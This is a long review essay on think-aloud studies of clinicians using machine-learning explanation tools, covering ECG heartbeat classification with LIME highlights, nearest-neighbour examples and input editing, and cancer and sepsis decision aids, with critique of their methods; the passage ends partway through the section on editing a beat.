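# Think-aloud studies of clinicians using machine-learning explanation tools

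## Why doctors are asked to judge a model, and what explanations offer them

Researchers have built machine-learning models that classify heartbeats, estimate the risk that a cancer will return, and recommend doses of fluids and drugs. In most designs a doctor makes the final decision, so the doctor must judge how much weight to give the model's output. Explanation tools are meant to help with that judgement by giving some indication of why the model produced its output. Think-aloud studies are one way to find out whether these tools help. Clinicians work through cases with a model and a tool, saying what they are thinking, and researchers analyse the recordings. These studies are small, often with ten to twenty-five participants. Most of the models in them are also small and do a single task, unlike the general-purpose language models that clinicians now use as well.

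In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) showed 14 physicians and medical students a model's predictions about heartbeats. The screen displayed one beat, at most a second and a half long, from an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. It also gave a predicted class, such as "normal" or "ventricular ectopic" (an abnormal beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers), and a probability. Coloured highlights marked the parts of the trace that counted most towards the prediction. The participants had to decide what kind of beat it was, and therefore whether to believe the model. Eight of them had trouble working out how reliable a prediction was. One said of an odd-shaped beat that "it seems high probability for a weird looking one like this". Another felt sure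 that a beat was supraventricular (starting above the lower chambers) and could not see why the model gave that class a low probability.

### What an average leaves out

Overall accuracy would not have helped the doctors much. Suresh and colleagues trained their model on 81,123 heartbeats, and it classified 98.3% of another 20,284 correctly. But 89.3% of the beats in the dataset were normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would have scored about 89%. The model was right on 99.6% of normal beats, but on only 70.5% of supraventricular ectopic beats (2.7% of the data) and 70.4% of fusion beats, which combine a normal and a ventricular beat (0.8% of the data). By these figures, the two rarest classes, about one beat in thirty, account for roughly three in five of the model's mistakes. Doctors seldom need help with ordinary beats. A second opinion would be worth having on the unusual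 ones, where this model is weakest. This is why Suresh and colleagues insist that users must know when to trust predictions "both on average and on a case-by-case basis".

In this literature, a prediction is the model's output for one case, such as a class of heartbeat or a risk of relapse. The training data are the past cases the developers used to fit the model, usually labeled with the right answers. The model has little chance to learn a kind of case that is rare in the training data.

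The probability score is the number that the model attaches to its prediction. If the model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 predictions with a score of 70% turn out to be right. The doctor still has to combine the score with everything else known about the patient. The standard rule for doing so is Bayes's theorem, which revises an initial estimate of the probability of a disease by the strength of the new evidence. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, thought that probably only a minority of clinicians used it in daily practice. The score also comes without the reason behind it. A score of 60% might mean that the beat is ambiguous and any cardiologist would hesitate over it, or that the training data held hardly any beats like it. These situations call for different responses, but the doctor can't tell from the score which one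 applies.

### Three kinds of explanation

An explanation here means information shown with one prediction that is meant to indicate why the model made it. *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (Anjara, Janik and colleagues, 2023) calls this a local explanation. A short decision tree hardly needs one, since a reader can follow it from top to bottom. For a neural network, somebody has to compute the explanation afterwards.

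Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the prediction. The scores are shown as highlighted stretches of an ECG trace, or as a ranking of variables in a patient record, such as age or blood pressure. LIME and SHAP are two common methods for calculating these scores.

An example-based explanation consists of past cases, often called nearest neighbours, that the model treats as similar to the present one. The doctor can look at these cases and their recorded diagnoses or outcomes, and decide whether the resemblance makes medical sense.

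With an input editor, a doctor can change the input and see how the output changes. A doctor who suspects that the model relies on a beat being narrow can widen the beat to test this.

Researchers disagree about whether doctors should use these explanations to judge single predictions. Anjara and colleagues quote an objection from Ghassemi and colleagues that current techniques can describe broadly how a system works, but that their explanations of individual decisions are unreliable or superficial. Anjara and colleagues reply that a local explanation supports a prediction in a simple and intuitive way, but leaves out the complex mathematics underneath. This is a large concession, because a simple account that convinces a doctor could still misdescribe what the model computed, and so lend unjustified support to its prediction. Earlier evidence was also discouraging when the heartbeat study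 appeared. Suresh and colleagues pointed to a series of experiments in which showing people feature weights, or more information about the model and its data, had not improved their decisions.

The law has nonetheless moved towards requiring explanation. Anjara and colleagues note that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for what became the EU's AI Act would require high-risk systems, including those used in clinical decisions, to help users interpret their outputs.

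### How clinicians reason without a model

An explanation has to fit into reasoning that is already under way, and psychologists have studied that reasoning since the early 1970s. Research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University observed doctors and students with standardised patients. One group had them think aloud, and the other had them comment afterwards on a videotape. Norman (2005) reports in *Research in clinical reasoning* that both groups saw clinicians form several possible diagnoses within a few minutes, then spend the rest of the encounter gathering information to rule them in or out. Beginners did this too, but experts differed in having better hypotheses. Success on one case only weakly predicted success on the next, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that diagnostic skill depends more on knowing the particular disease than on any general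 method.

Experienced doctors seem to save deliberate hypothesis-testing for hard cases. According to Elstein and Schwarz, they solve easy ones by recognising a pattern. The two researchers found evidence that doctors compare the patient with a specific patient they have seen before, and also evidence that they use a prototype, a general picture of the disease built up over many patients. Many psychologists now place pattern recognition and hypothesis-testing within dual-process theory, which separates fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a 2023 review, calls this theory the dominant account of clinical decision making. *Transforming clinical reasoning*, a 2026 review, still lists pattern recognition as the most common mode among experienced practitioners.

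Remembered cases can also mislead doctors, and Norman reports an ECG experiment that is directly relevant to explanation tools. Trainee doctors first studied a series of traces with short patient descriptions. Half the trainees were told that one trace, which showed a heart attack, came from a 55-year-old banker, and the other half were told it came from an 80-year-old woman. Later they all read a deliberately ambiguous trace from a 55-year-old banker. The correct diagnosis was left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Accuracy was 46% among trainees who had seen the heart attack attributed to the woman and 23% among those who had seen it attributed to the banker. Age and occupation were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which Norman takes as a sign that the doctors were unaware the earlier case had influenced them.

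Example-based explanations deliberately show doctors past cases. Suresh and colleagues, citing a 1999 paper by Caruana and colleagues, make a good argument for this approach. Medical training works through cases, so doctors should be comfortable with explanations in that form. The banker experiment suggests a risk, since a past case that resembles the patient's in some irrelevant way might lead the doctor to the wrong answer. Input editing seems well suited to hypothesis-testing. Feature attribution is harder to match to how doctors reason, because they think in clinical concepts, such as a missing P-wave (the small bump that normally precedes the main spike of a beat), and a patch of colour on the trace doesn't identify the concept.

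*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one reason recommendations often fail to influence experts may be that doctors reason quickly from patterns and have already formed a judgement by the time the second opinion arrives. Nearly all the older research concerns diagnosis, though. Norman admitted that little was known about how doctors choose treatments, which is what Sivaraman and colleagues set out to support.

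### What clinicians said they wanted

Developers can interview clinicians before building a tool. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 minutes to an hour each. The clinicians discussed imagined cases and did not use a model. Those in intensive care imagined an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. Those in the emergency department imagined a patient who looked well but whom a triage model had ranked as high-risk.

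The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to colleagues, patients and others. They wanted to know which variables influenced a prediction so they could compare them with their own assessment of the patient, especially when they disagreed with the prediction. One junior doctor said a number alone would still be usable but would carry less weight than one whose meaning was clear. The explanations they wanted also depended on what they could do next. For instance, showing that age drove a risk score is of little use if the follow-up is the same at every age.

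High overall accuracy was not enough for the clinicians. Sensitivity and specificity mattered when a department was deciding whether to adopt a tool, but continued use depended on whether the tool kept being right about their own patients. They would accept an imperfect model as long as they understood why it fell short, for example because it had no access to some part of the patient's history. They liked the idea of a certainty score and suggested that the system raise an alarm only when the score was very high, because too many alarms already wore them down.

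The clinicians were less enthusiastic about being shown similar past patients. They could see the value for working out a diagnosis, but it did not appeal to them in intensive care or the emergency department, where time is short. They also questioned what "similar" would mean, since two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes. One senior clinician was inclined to think that if something was on a computer, "somebody had already figured it out", so some doctors may not feel the need for an explanation at all.

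These interviews produced a useful list of requirements, but they are weak evidence of how clinicians behave. Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed people at one children's hospital, chosen because they were easy to reach and already familiar with machine-learning tools. They called the work exploratory and left open whether a tool that met the requirements would be useful.

Later work gives some reason to doubt that clinicians' stated preferences are enough to decide which explanations are useful. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), a survey built around a model that predicts death in hospital from admission notes, showing similar patients built more trust than highlighting text, even though the clinicians criticised the accuracy of the matches. One participant preferred the highlights because they save time. Preferences therefore vary with the task, the person and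 what the researchers put on the screen. Clinicians' attitudes can also differ from their actions. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations made clinicians more confident in a treatment model but did not appear to change how often they agreed with its recommendations. An interview would have detected the added confidence but not the unchanged rate of agreement.

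Watching clinicians work with a real model's output takes more work, and many studies skip it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications. Of these, 84 had no user study, another 39 did not evaluate the explanation itself, and only 82 met all the review's criteria.

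In four think-aloud studies between 2022 and 2026, researchers watched clinicians use these tools. In 2022 Suresh and colleagues gave 14 physicians and medical students highlighted segments, nearest neighbours and an input editor for a heartbeat task. In 2023 Anjara and colleagues showed ten oncologists predictions of lung cancer relapse from a model with 68% accuracy, alongside the past patients who had most influenced each prediction. The same year Sivaraman and colleagues had 24 intensive-care clinicians decide on treatment for real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a model that recommended fluids and blood-pressure drugs. In 2026 Sivaraman and colleagues studied sepsis again, giving 25 physicians eight kinds of AI-derived information, ranging from risk scores to what other doctors had done for similar patients.

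## What thinking aloud reveals about reasoning

All four studies use what clinicians said as evidence of how they reasoned. Psychologists long doubted that this was legitimate. After behaviourism displaced the introspective methods of the early laboratories, they usually held that people's accounts of their own thinking could suggest hypotheses but not test them. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) set out the theory behind the modern think-aloud method, and they expanded the paper into a book in 1984. They proposed treating speech like reaction times or eye movements, as behaviour that a theory of thinking has to account for. They argued that a psychologist who records speech needs a theory of how people produce it, just as a physicist who weighs objects needs at least a rough theory of the balance.

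### What people can put into words

The theory starts from a standard model of memory, in which long-term memory is large and slow to search. Short-term memory (many psychologists now speak of working memory) holds the few items a person is attending to, perhaps four. People can say aloud what is in short-term memory, but they cannot report a step that never passed through it. An adult who adds 3 and 4 can report only the 7, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 mentally can report more steps as they go, such as working out 7 times 45, carrying a 3, getting 315, and going on to 765.

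Thinking aloud should do little harm to people's reasoning as long as they only voice what they are attending to anyway. Thoughts that are already in words take no extra effort to say. People have to find words for shapes and images, presumably including ECG traces, which takes time but should leave the course of their thinking much the same.

Ericsson and Simon checked these predictions against earlier experiments. In one, by Karpf (1973), 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart, and 20 others worked in silence. The groups did not differ reliably in how many problems they solved, but the talkers took about 50% longer. In another comparison, seven people who thought aloud while working on logic proofs explored essentially the same correct and mistaken paths as 64 people who had worked silently. Few such comparisons existed in 1980, but a 2011 meta-analysis of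 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), though it tended to lengthen the task.

### Explaining is a different task

The prediction changes when a researcher asks for reasons, because people may then have to produce thoughts they would not otherwise have had. Gagné and Smith (1962) gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and had some of them state a reason for every move. That group needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey (1971) found a similar reduction in moves among people who stated their reasons silently, so the benefit seems to come from working out the reasons and not from talking. In the 2011 meta-analysis, people who had to describe or explain what they were doing also outperformed those who worked in silence.

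This effect would be welcome in teaching, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how doctors ordinarily use a model, since the doctors in the study may be reasoning more carefully than they would on the ward. The nearest thing to a clinical test in Ericsson and Simon's review is a study by Baranowski, in which psychologists made two rounds of clinical judgements. In the second round, some of them had to talk, and the experimenter asked questions whenever a case seemed to need more explanation. They took two or three times as long as they had in silence. Formulas fitted to their judgements also carried over less well between rounds than those for psychologists who stayed silent throughout, which suggests that talking changed how much weight the psychologists gave to each piece of information. Thinking aloud could therefore distort what studies of AI tools mostly try to measure,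 which is how much weight doctors give to a model's output.

The reliability of people's reports also depends on when they speak. During the task, they draw on short-term memory. Afterwards, some of what it held is gone, so they must search long-term memory and may recall the wrong episode, especially after a run of similar cases. Broad questions at the end of a session, such as how someone did the tasks, get even less reliable answers, because people can answer them from general ideas about how such tasks should be done.

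Ericsson and Simon illustrate the point with a researcher who wants to know whether someone solved a problem by way of an intermediate goal. If the researcher asks directly, a "yes" is weak evidence, since the person could say it without remembering anything. It is much stronger evidence if the person says during the task, unprompted, that they are now trying to reach that goal. By this standard, a doctor who mentions a missing P-wave while looking at the trace gives better evidence than one who agrees afterwards that the highlights were helpful.

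### Hidden causes and silent steps

The best-known attack on verbal reports came from Nisbett and Wilson in 1977. As Ericsson and Simon describe it, the work showed in a variety of settings that people who explained their own behaviour afterwards were no better than observers at identifying its causes. Ericsson and Simon accepted the finding but thought it had little bearing on thinking aloud, because Nisbett and Wilson had asked, after the event, for information that their participants had never attended to. In one experiment they asked how people would have reacted to a story if some passages had been missing. People can only guess at the answer, and their poor guesses do not discredit a report of what someone was thinking at the time.

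This reply works, but it doesn't cover everything the clinical studies rely on. A doctor who says that a beat looks wide is reporting a thought, but one who says that the explanation made her more willing to accept the prediction is making a claim about causes, which she may understand no better than a bystander. To test that claim, researchers have to change what the screen shows and see whether decisions change. In 2023 Sivaraman and colleagues recorded each treatment choice as well as what clinicians said, so they could see that explanations raised confidence without visibly changing agreement with the AI.

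Fast recognition also leaves people with almost nothing to report. Ericsson and Simon estimate that recognising a familiar pattern takes perhaps 50 to 100 milliseconds, with only the result reaching short-term memory. Practice makes more of a skill work this way, so a beginner may be able to describe steps that an expert cannot. Ericsson and Simon cite observations that chess grandmasters tended not to mention the information that led them straight to a move. Experienced doctors, who solve easy cases by recognising a pattern, will likewise give a diagnosis and say little about how they reached it. If the researcher presses for more, the doctors have to construct an account. People also tend to fall silent when a problem takes up all their attention, so the record can be thin on the hardest cases as well as the easiest.

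This makes a clinician's silence about a model hard to interpret. Sivaraman and colleagues placed seven of their 24 clinicians in a group that ignored the AI, because nothing in the transcripts indicated that it had affected their decisions. In 3 of this group's 21 AI-assisted decisions, the clinician did not mention the recommendation, although it was on the screen. They may have dismissed it at a glance, but a recommendation that tipped a close decision could have produced the same transcript.

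### What the researchers asked clinicians to say

The lung cancer study followed the original method most closely. Anjara and colleagues began with two practice tasks. In one, each oncologist voiced the thoughts behind that morning's choice of shoes. The researchers then explained the difference between thoughts and analyses, and said they did not want analyses. Noticing the rain and concluding that white shoes were a bad idea counted as a thought, while saying that one had decided on brown shoes because the rain would not mark them counted as an analysis. The researchers asked "Can you tell me what you are thinking?" when they showed the prediction and again when they added the explanation. They reminded anyone who went quiet to keep talking.

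The distinction is subtle because both remarks about the shoes contain a reason. In the thought, the reason is part of making the choice, whereas the analysis explains a choice already made. The exercise was also an odd way to practise saying thoughts as they occur, because the oncologists had chosen their shoes some hours earlier. In sessions of 13 to 18 minutes, they looked at static mock-ups for two patients and did not have to choose a treatment, so the recordings mostly capture first impressions of a display rather than reasoning towards a decision.

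Suresh and colleagues asked participants to think out loud about each heartbeat, describing how they were reaching a decision, how they were incorporating the model's output, and whether their view of the model had changed. Doctors who might otherwise have glanced at the prediction and moved on had to consider how they were using it. This suited a test of the tools, and the sessions are good evidence of what doctors can make of an explanation when asked to engage with it, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do so unasked.

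In the 2026 sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues used open-ended prompts to get doctors to explain their reasoning. They recruited clinical fellows, who have finished their residency and are starting to make decisions independently, and had them imagine preparing for morning rounds. The experimenter played a trainee shadowing them and told them to "explain to me how you are reasoning about the information you have". If a fellow stopped talking, the experimenter asked, "What are you thinking right now?"

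Doctors in teaching hospitals talk to trainees every day, so the set-up probably felt natural, but it still elicits explanation in Ericsson and Simon's sense. A doctor addressing a trainee has to find words the trainee will follow, and may give reasons that played no part in the decision or put the steps in a neater order than they occurred. Doctors also expect to defend a plan for morning rounds in front of colleagues.

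Doctors who are instructed to justify themselves will deliberate more, so the sessions are likely to understate how often a busy doctor accepts or dismisses a model without much thought. They are also likely to contain more medical reasons than the doctors would otherwise have considered. Comparisons between tools are safer than absolute claims, because the same instruction applied to every tool in a study. Even so, some explanations are easier to talk about than others. A doctor who has to keep talking can describe many shapes in a set of past heartbeats but has much less to describe in a coloured patch on the trace, which could explain part of the difference between the two in the transcripts.

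### From a recording to a finding

Researchers usually transcribe the recordings, label passages with short codes, and group the codes into themes. In a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues used software to transcribe 12.6 hours of speech and corrected the text by hand. After a first reading, they drew up 23 codes for kinds of decision-making behaviour. Two researchers applied the codes to the section of each transcript about each patient, then met to resolve disagreements and refine the definitions.

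The 2026 team kept a more detailed record. At least two of three researchers coded each transcript, and they used the screen recordings to note which piece of AI information the doctor was looking at. They labelled every hypothesis, uncertainty and plan, and tracked what happened to each one. This gave them 544 codes, which they sorted once within each patient's case and once across all the cases.

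Before looking at the AI, one doctor planned to give no fluid and to stop the second of two blood-pressure drugs. After trying out options on the screen, the doctor chose to give diuretics, which remove fluid from the body, and to continue both drugs. The method reveals this change because the coders logged the order of events. For the same patient, Sivaraman and colleagues found a link between seeing diuretics mentioned on the screen and deciding to give them, even though the doctors gave differing accounts of whether the AI had influenced them. This partly answers Nisbett and Wilson's objection, because the link doesn't depend on the doctors' own accounts of what influenced them. However, there were only five or six decisions for each combination of patient and AI display.

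The 2022 heartbeat study and the 2023 lung cancer study used looser procedures. In the heartbeat study, Suresh and colleagues rewatched all their videos, pulled out relevant remarks and actions, and grouped them into themes, using both ideas they already had and new ones from the material. They do not say how many people did this. In the lung cancer study, two researchers independently annotated half the transcripts, agreed on a coding scheme with a senior colleague, and then coded the full set together. Two of the ten oncologists had answered in Spanish, and the project manager translated their transcripts, which might have obscured a distinction as fine as the one between a thought and an analysis.

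Joint coding and discussion produce a single agreed reading. They do not tell anyone how often two people working separately would have labelled the same remark in the same way. This matters most when a code requires interpretation, as a short example from the heartbeat study shows. One participant was looking at an abnormal beat that the model had wrongly classed as normal. A coder could divide her remark into four parts:

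| What she said | Possible code | What the coder has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't think this is normal" | Initial judgement: abnormal | Very little |
| "seeing that the machine thinks normal" | Attention to the prediction | Very little, since she mentions it herself |
| The main spike is small, and the slope of the T-wave (the wave that follows it) is normal | Clinical reasons for the prediction | That she looked for these features because of the prediction |
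| "I'll put this in the normal category" | Final decision: normal | Nothing |

Suresh and colleagues class the sequence as rationalisation, meaning that she first leaned towards the right answer and then found reasons for the model's wrong one. The transcript strongly supports this order of events. But the label also depends on the prediction being wrong, a fact that comes from outside the transcript. If the model had been right, the same four steps would have looked like a doctor reconsidering and catching her own mistake.

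The instruction to think aloud makes the third row harder to interpret. The doctor had agreed to say how she was reaching her decision, so once she moved towards the model's answer, she needed reasons to give for it. She may have been persuaded by the small spike and the normal slope. She may equally have deferred to the model and then found those features because she had to keep talking. Her answer was wrong either way, but the remedies would be different. Better information about heartbeats might help a doctor persuaded by the features, while one who deferred needs a reason to doubt the model.

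### What "seven of fourteen" can support

Suresh and colleagues found that seven of their 14 participants went through a process like this one. The behaviour therefore does occur when medically trained people work with a real model's errors, but the count is a poor estimate of how common it is among doctors. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 77%.

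The researchers recruited the 14 participants through personal and professional networks rather than at random, and three were medical students. People who know the researchers may be more patient with an experimental tool, or better informed about machine learning, than the average doctor. A confidence interval does not account for such bias, and its direction is unclear.

The figure also depends on the task design. The researchers chose the heartbeats so that 4 of the 12 predictions in each condition were wrong, although the model was wrong on fewer than 2% of its test beats. Participants therefore had far more chances to be misled than they would in ordinary use. A participant who rationalised once counts the same as one who did it repeatedly, and some of the other seven may have rationalised without saying so.

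Recruiting from one hospital brings other problems. For the lung cancer study, a computer scientist on the project team emailed the oncologists at a single hospital. Eleven of the 20 invited agreed, but the researchers later excluded one who had helped develop the model. The other ten all knew the same electronic record system and probably shared many local habits. The 24 clinicians in the 2023 sepsis study also came from one large hospital system. The 2026 team also recruited fellows from elsewhere in the United States. This was sensible because Sivaraman and colleagues, who observed intensive-care teams before the think-aloud sessions, found that practice varied dramatically even between units of the same system.

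Percentages from such samples should not be applied to other hospitals. A description of how doctors reason is more useful elsewhere. Another team can look for doctors who start with the right answer, see a wrong prediction and then find reasons to support it, and measure how often this happens in a larger and more varied group.

Qualitative researchers often defend a small sample by claiming saturation, the point at which further sessions stop producing new ideas. Anjara and colleagues judged that they had reached it after six of their ten calls. They based this on discussing their initial thoughts with an independent senior researcher, and they transcribed and analysed the recordings only after all the calls were finished. The claim therefore rests on the interviewers' impressions rather than a count of new codes. It can also apply only to the people they recruited and the two displays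 they showed.

Six sessions will probably reveal the common reactions to a display, but they could easily miss a rarer one. If one oncologist in three would react in a particular way, the chance that none of six randomly chosen oncologists would show that reaction is about 9%. If only one in ten would, the chance is 53%. A rarer reaction, such as accepting every prediction without question, could still do a good deal of harm in a large hospital.

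## The heartbeat study: three ways to explain a classifier

The participant who persuaded herself that an abnormal beat was normal was using the screen with coloured highlights. On other screens, she could compare the beat with 50 past ones, or change its shape and see whether the prediction changed. Suresh and colleagues wanted to know which of these would help doctors judge a prediction. How far their answer holds depends on how they built the screens and how much of each heartbeat the model received.

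### The parts of a heartbeat

A healthy beat leaves three marks on an ECG. The P-wave appears as the electrical signal spreads through the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The QRS complex is the tall, narrow spike that follows when the signal reaches the ventricles, the lower chambers. Its highest point is the R-peak. The T-wave is a broader bump that appears as the ventricles recover.

An ectopic beat starts somewhere other than the heart's usual pacemaker. If it starts in a ventricle, the signal spreads slowly and the QRS complex is wide and oddly shaped. A supraventricular beat enters the ventricles by the normal route, so its QRS complex usually looks much like those around it. Doctors have to look instead for a missing or misshapen P-wave and a beat that comes too soon. A fusion beat occurs when a normal signal and a ventricular one collide.

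Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepArrhythmia* that both kinds of ectopic beat can arrive early and be followed by a pause, so a reader needs both shape and timing. In one recording they describe, the beats come about 0.8 seconds apart until one arrives after only 0.66 seconds, followed by a gap of 0.99 seconds. The early beat is supraventricular and its QRS complex is as narrow as the others, so on a strip of a dozen beats it stands out by its timing.

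### The data and the model

Suresh and colleagues took their heartbeat data from PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*, a public collection whose compilers deliberately included some uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias. At least two cardiologists labelled each recording independently and then settled their disagreements, which produced about 110,000 labelled beats. *High quality ECG dataset based on MIT-BIH recordings for improved heartbeats classification* (2024) reports that the recordings come from a study of 47 people in the late 1970s.

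Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh (2018), in *ECG Heartbeat Classification*, had already cut these recordings into single beats. They used one ECG lead (one electrical view of the heart), located the R-peaks in each ten-second window, and took the median gap between peaks as the normal length of a beat. For each peak, they kept a stretch 1.2 times that length and padded it with zeros so that every example had the same size. In the version that Suresh and colleagues used, each example lasts at most 1.5 seconds at 125 measurements a second, so the model receives fewer than 190 numbers per example.

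The stretch of signal on the screen appears to start at the R-peak, since Suresh and colleagues describe the T-wave as "the spike at the beginning of the signal". If so, it leaves out the beat's own P-wave, which comes before the R-peak, and any P-wave on the screen belongs to the next beat. The several doctors who looked for a P-wave were probably looking at the wrong one. Suresh and colleagues do not list this among the study's limitations.

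The cut also removes the gap before the beat, which would show that the beat came early, but some timing information survives. In the recording that Li and colleagues describe, the same rule would keep about 0.96 seconds after the early beat's R-peak and stop just before the next peak. For an ordinary beat in that recording, the window would include the next peak. A network could learn to use the presence or absence of a second peak, a cue that a doctor studying the beat's shape might never think of.

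The classes follow an industry standard, and they don't quite match everyday medical usage:

| Class | Beats in the class | Share of the data | Accuracy on test beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal beats, bundle branch blocks, and late "escape" beats from the atria or the node below them | 89.3% | 99.6% |
| Supraventricular ectopic | Early beats from the atria or that node | 2.7% | 70.5% |
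| Ventricular ectopic | Early beats and escape beats from the ventricles | 7.1% | 95.7% |
| Fusion | Blends of a normal and a ventricular beat | 0.8% | 70.4% |
| All four | | | 98.3% |

Bundle branch block widens the QRS complex, yet it counts as "normal" here. A doctor could therefore correctly spot an abnormality and still disagree with the label. Suresh and colleagues reduced this risk by telling participants at the start which types of beat each class contained.

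The model uses a neural network design from Kachuee and colleagues. Its early layers slide small filters along the trace to pick out local shapes. Two layers of 32 units each combine the results, and an output layer gives a probability for each class. Kachuee and colleagues had balanced the classes by generating extra examples of the rare beats. Suresh and colleagues deliberately left this step out to see whether their tools would reveal that some classes were under-represented, so the model's weakness on rare beats was partly a result of the study's design.

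Even the 70% figures may be too high. The training and test sets contain almost exactly 80% and 20% of the beats, which suggests that someone split the data by beat rather than by patient. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* explains that consecutive beats from one patient have similar shapes, so a network tested on a random selection of beats can score well by memorising the patients. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025) recommends keeping all of a patient's beats in the same set. Li and colleagues tested another network on the same database with both kinds of split. It found 90.0% of the supraventricular beats and 87.5% of the fusion beats with a random split, but only 9.7% and 0.5% when the training and test sets contained different patients.

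Suresh and colleagues do not say which kind of split they used. If it was random, the problem affects the explanations as well as the accuracy. Some of the "similar past beats" on the screen could have come from the same patient a few minutes earlier, and they would match much more closely than anything the model could retrieve for a new patient.

### Highlighted segments

The coloured highlights came from LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed to work with any classifier (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). It replaces the complicated model with a very simple one that behaves similarly for cases close to the one being explained.

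LIME first divides the input into pieces that a person could recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of a photograph. It then makes a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of pieces switched off, and runs every copy through the model. This shows how the predicted probability changes as different pieces disappear. Finally, LIME fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that remain close to the original. In symbols, it chooses the scores w that minimise

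Σ π(z) · [f(z) − w·z′]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here x is the original input and z is an altered copy. The list z′ records whether each piece of the copy is on (1) or off (0), and f(z) is the model's probability for that copy. D measures how far the copy is from the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. A cap on the number of non-zero scores keeps the result short enough to read.

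Suppose a network gives a beat a 90% probability of being ventricular. If that probability typically falls by 60 points when the QRS complex is switched off and by 5 points when the T-wave is switched off, the QRS complex gets a score of about 0.6 and the T-wave about 0.05. A screen could then highlight the QRS complex.

Suresh and colleagues highlighted a point on the trace only if it scored above the 80th percentile for that beat and belonged to a continuous run of high-scoring points. They required continuous runs because they reasoned that doctors think about regions of an ECG and would have no use for scattered dots. Because the percentile is relative to each beat, about a fifth of the points will pass that threshold whether their scores are large or tiny. A beat on which LIME found nothing important can therefore look much like one on which it found a clear cause.

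Some important features of a heartbeat are also hard to show with LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No single patch of the photograph explains the prediction, because the tint is everywhere. The width of a QRS complex poses a similar problem, since switching the complex off shows that the model relies on it but not that the model responds to its width. This is one likely reason many participants had trouble working out what a highlight was supposed to mean.

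Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that a linear formula may fit badly if the model's behaviour changes sharply around the case. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. The screen in the heartbeat study showed the class, the probability and the highlights, but not the fit. A doctor who saw a senseless highlight could not tell whether the network was using a senseless cue or LIME had described the network badly.

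### Fifty past heartbeats

For the example-based screen, Suresh and colleagues used the network's own internal description of each beat. By the last hidden layer, just before the output, the network has reduced the trace to 32 numbers. Suresh and colleagues computed these for all the training beats. When a new beat came in, they computed its 32 numbers and measured the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance to every training beat:

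d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₃₂ − b₃₂)²].

The screen showed the 50 training beats with the smallest distances. Comparing the raw traces would have been simpler, but small shifts in position can make two medically similar beats look far apart. The network's 32 numbers should capture the features it has learned for telling the classes apart.

A bar chart showed how many of the 50 neighbours belonged to each class, and the largest class served as the prediction. Next to it was a row of 50 dots, coloured by class and ordered from most to least similar. The doctor could drag a selection box along the row to see the traces of the selected beats overlaid in a single plot, which looked almost like one line if the beats were alike and like a tangle if they varied.

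The dots show only the order of the neighbours. Suresh and colleagues tried spacing them by actual distance but dropped the idea because the distances meant nothing to users and the dots bunched together. Showing only the order made the display easier to use but removed a possible warning that the matches are poor. The program always returns 50 neighbours, even for a beat that resembles nothing in the training data, and the row of dots looks just as orderly for such a beat. The doctor has to notice the poor matches from the overlaid traces.

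Suresh and colleagues give an example of what the traces can add. Of a beat's 50 neighbours, 30 are supraventricular and 20 are normal. A screen with only a score would show this as "supraventricular, 60%".

The row of dots already provides more detail. Of the 15 closest neighbours, 12 are supraventricular and 3 are normal, so the other 35 must include 18 supraventricular beats and 17 normal ones. The supraventricular share is 80% among the closest beats and about half among the rest, so the beats most like this one support the prediction more strongly than the overall 60% suggests.

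The doctor can then look at the traces. Most of the closest 15, including the three normal ones, have the same shape as the new beat, so part of the uncertainty comes from normal beats that look supraventricular. Most of the 15 most distant neighbours have a similar overall shape but a taller T-wave than the supraventricular beats, so the doctor can check the T-wave in the new beat. If it is low, the doctor may settle on supraventricular with more confidence. If it is borderline, the doctor may decide that the trace is ambiguous and ask a colleague or order another test.

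This is much more useful than the 60% figure alone, but it should not settle the diagnosis. As Li and colleagues note, supraventricular beats differ from normal ones mainly in their timing and P-waves. A difference in T-waves might reflect a few patients in a small database. The doctor also finds the difference by eye. The display accurately shows that the network placed these beats close together, but the network may have done so because of another feature that varies with the T-wave.

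### Changing the beat

A doctor who suspects that the T-wave matters can use the input editor to flatten it and see whether more of the neighbours become supraventricular.

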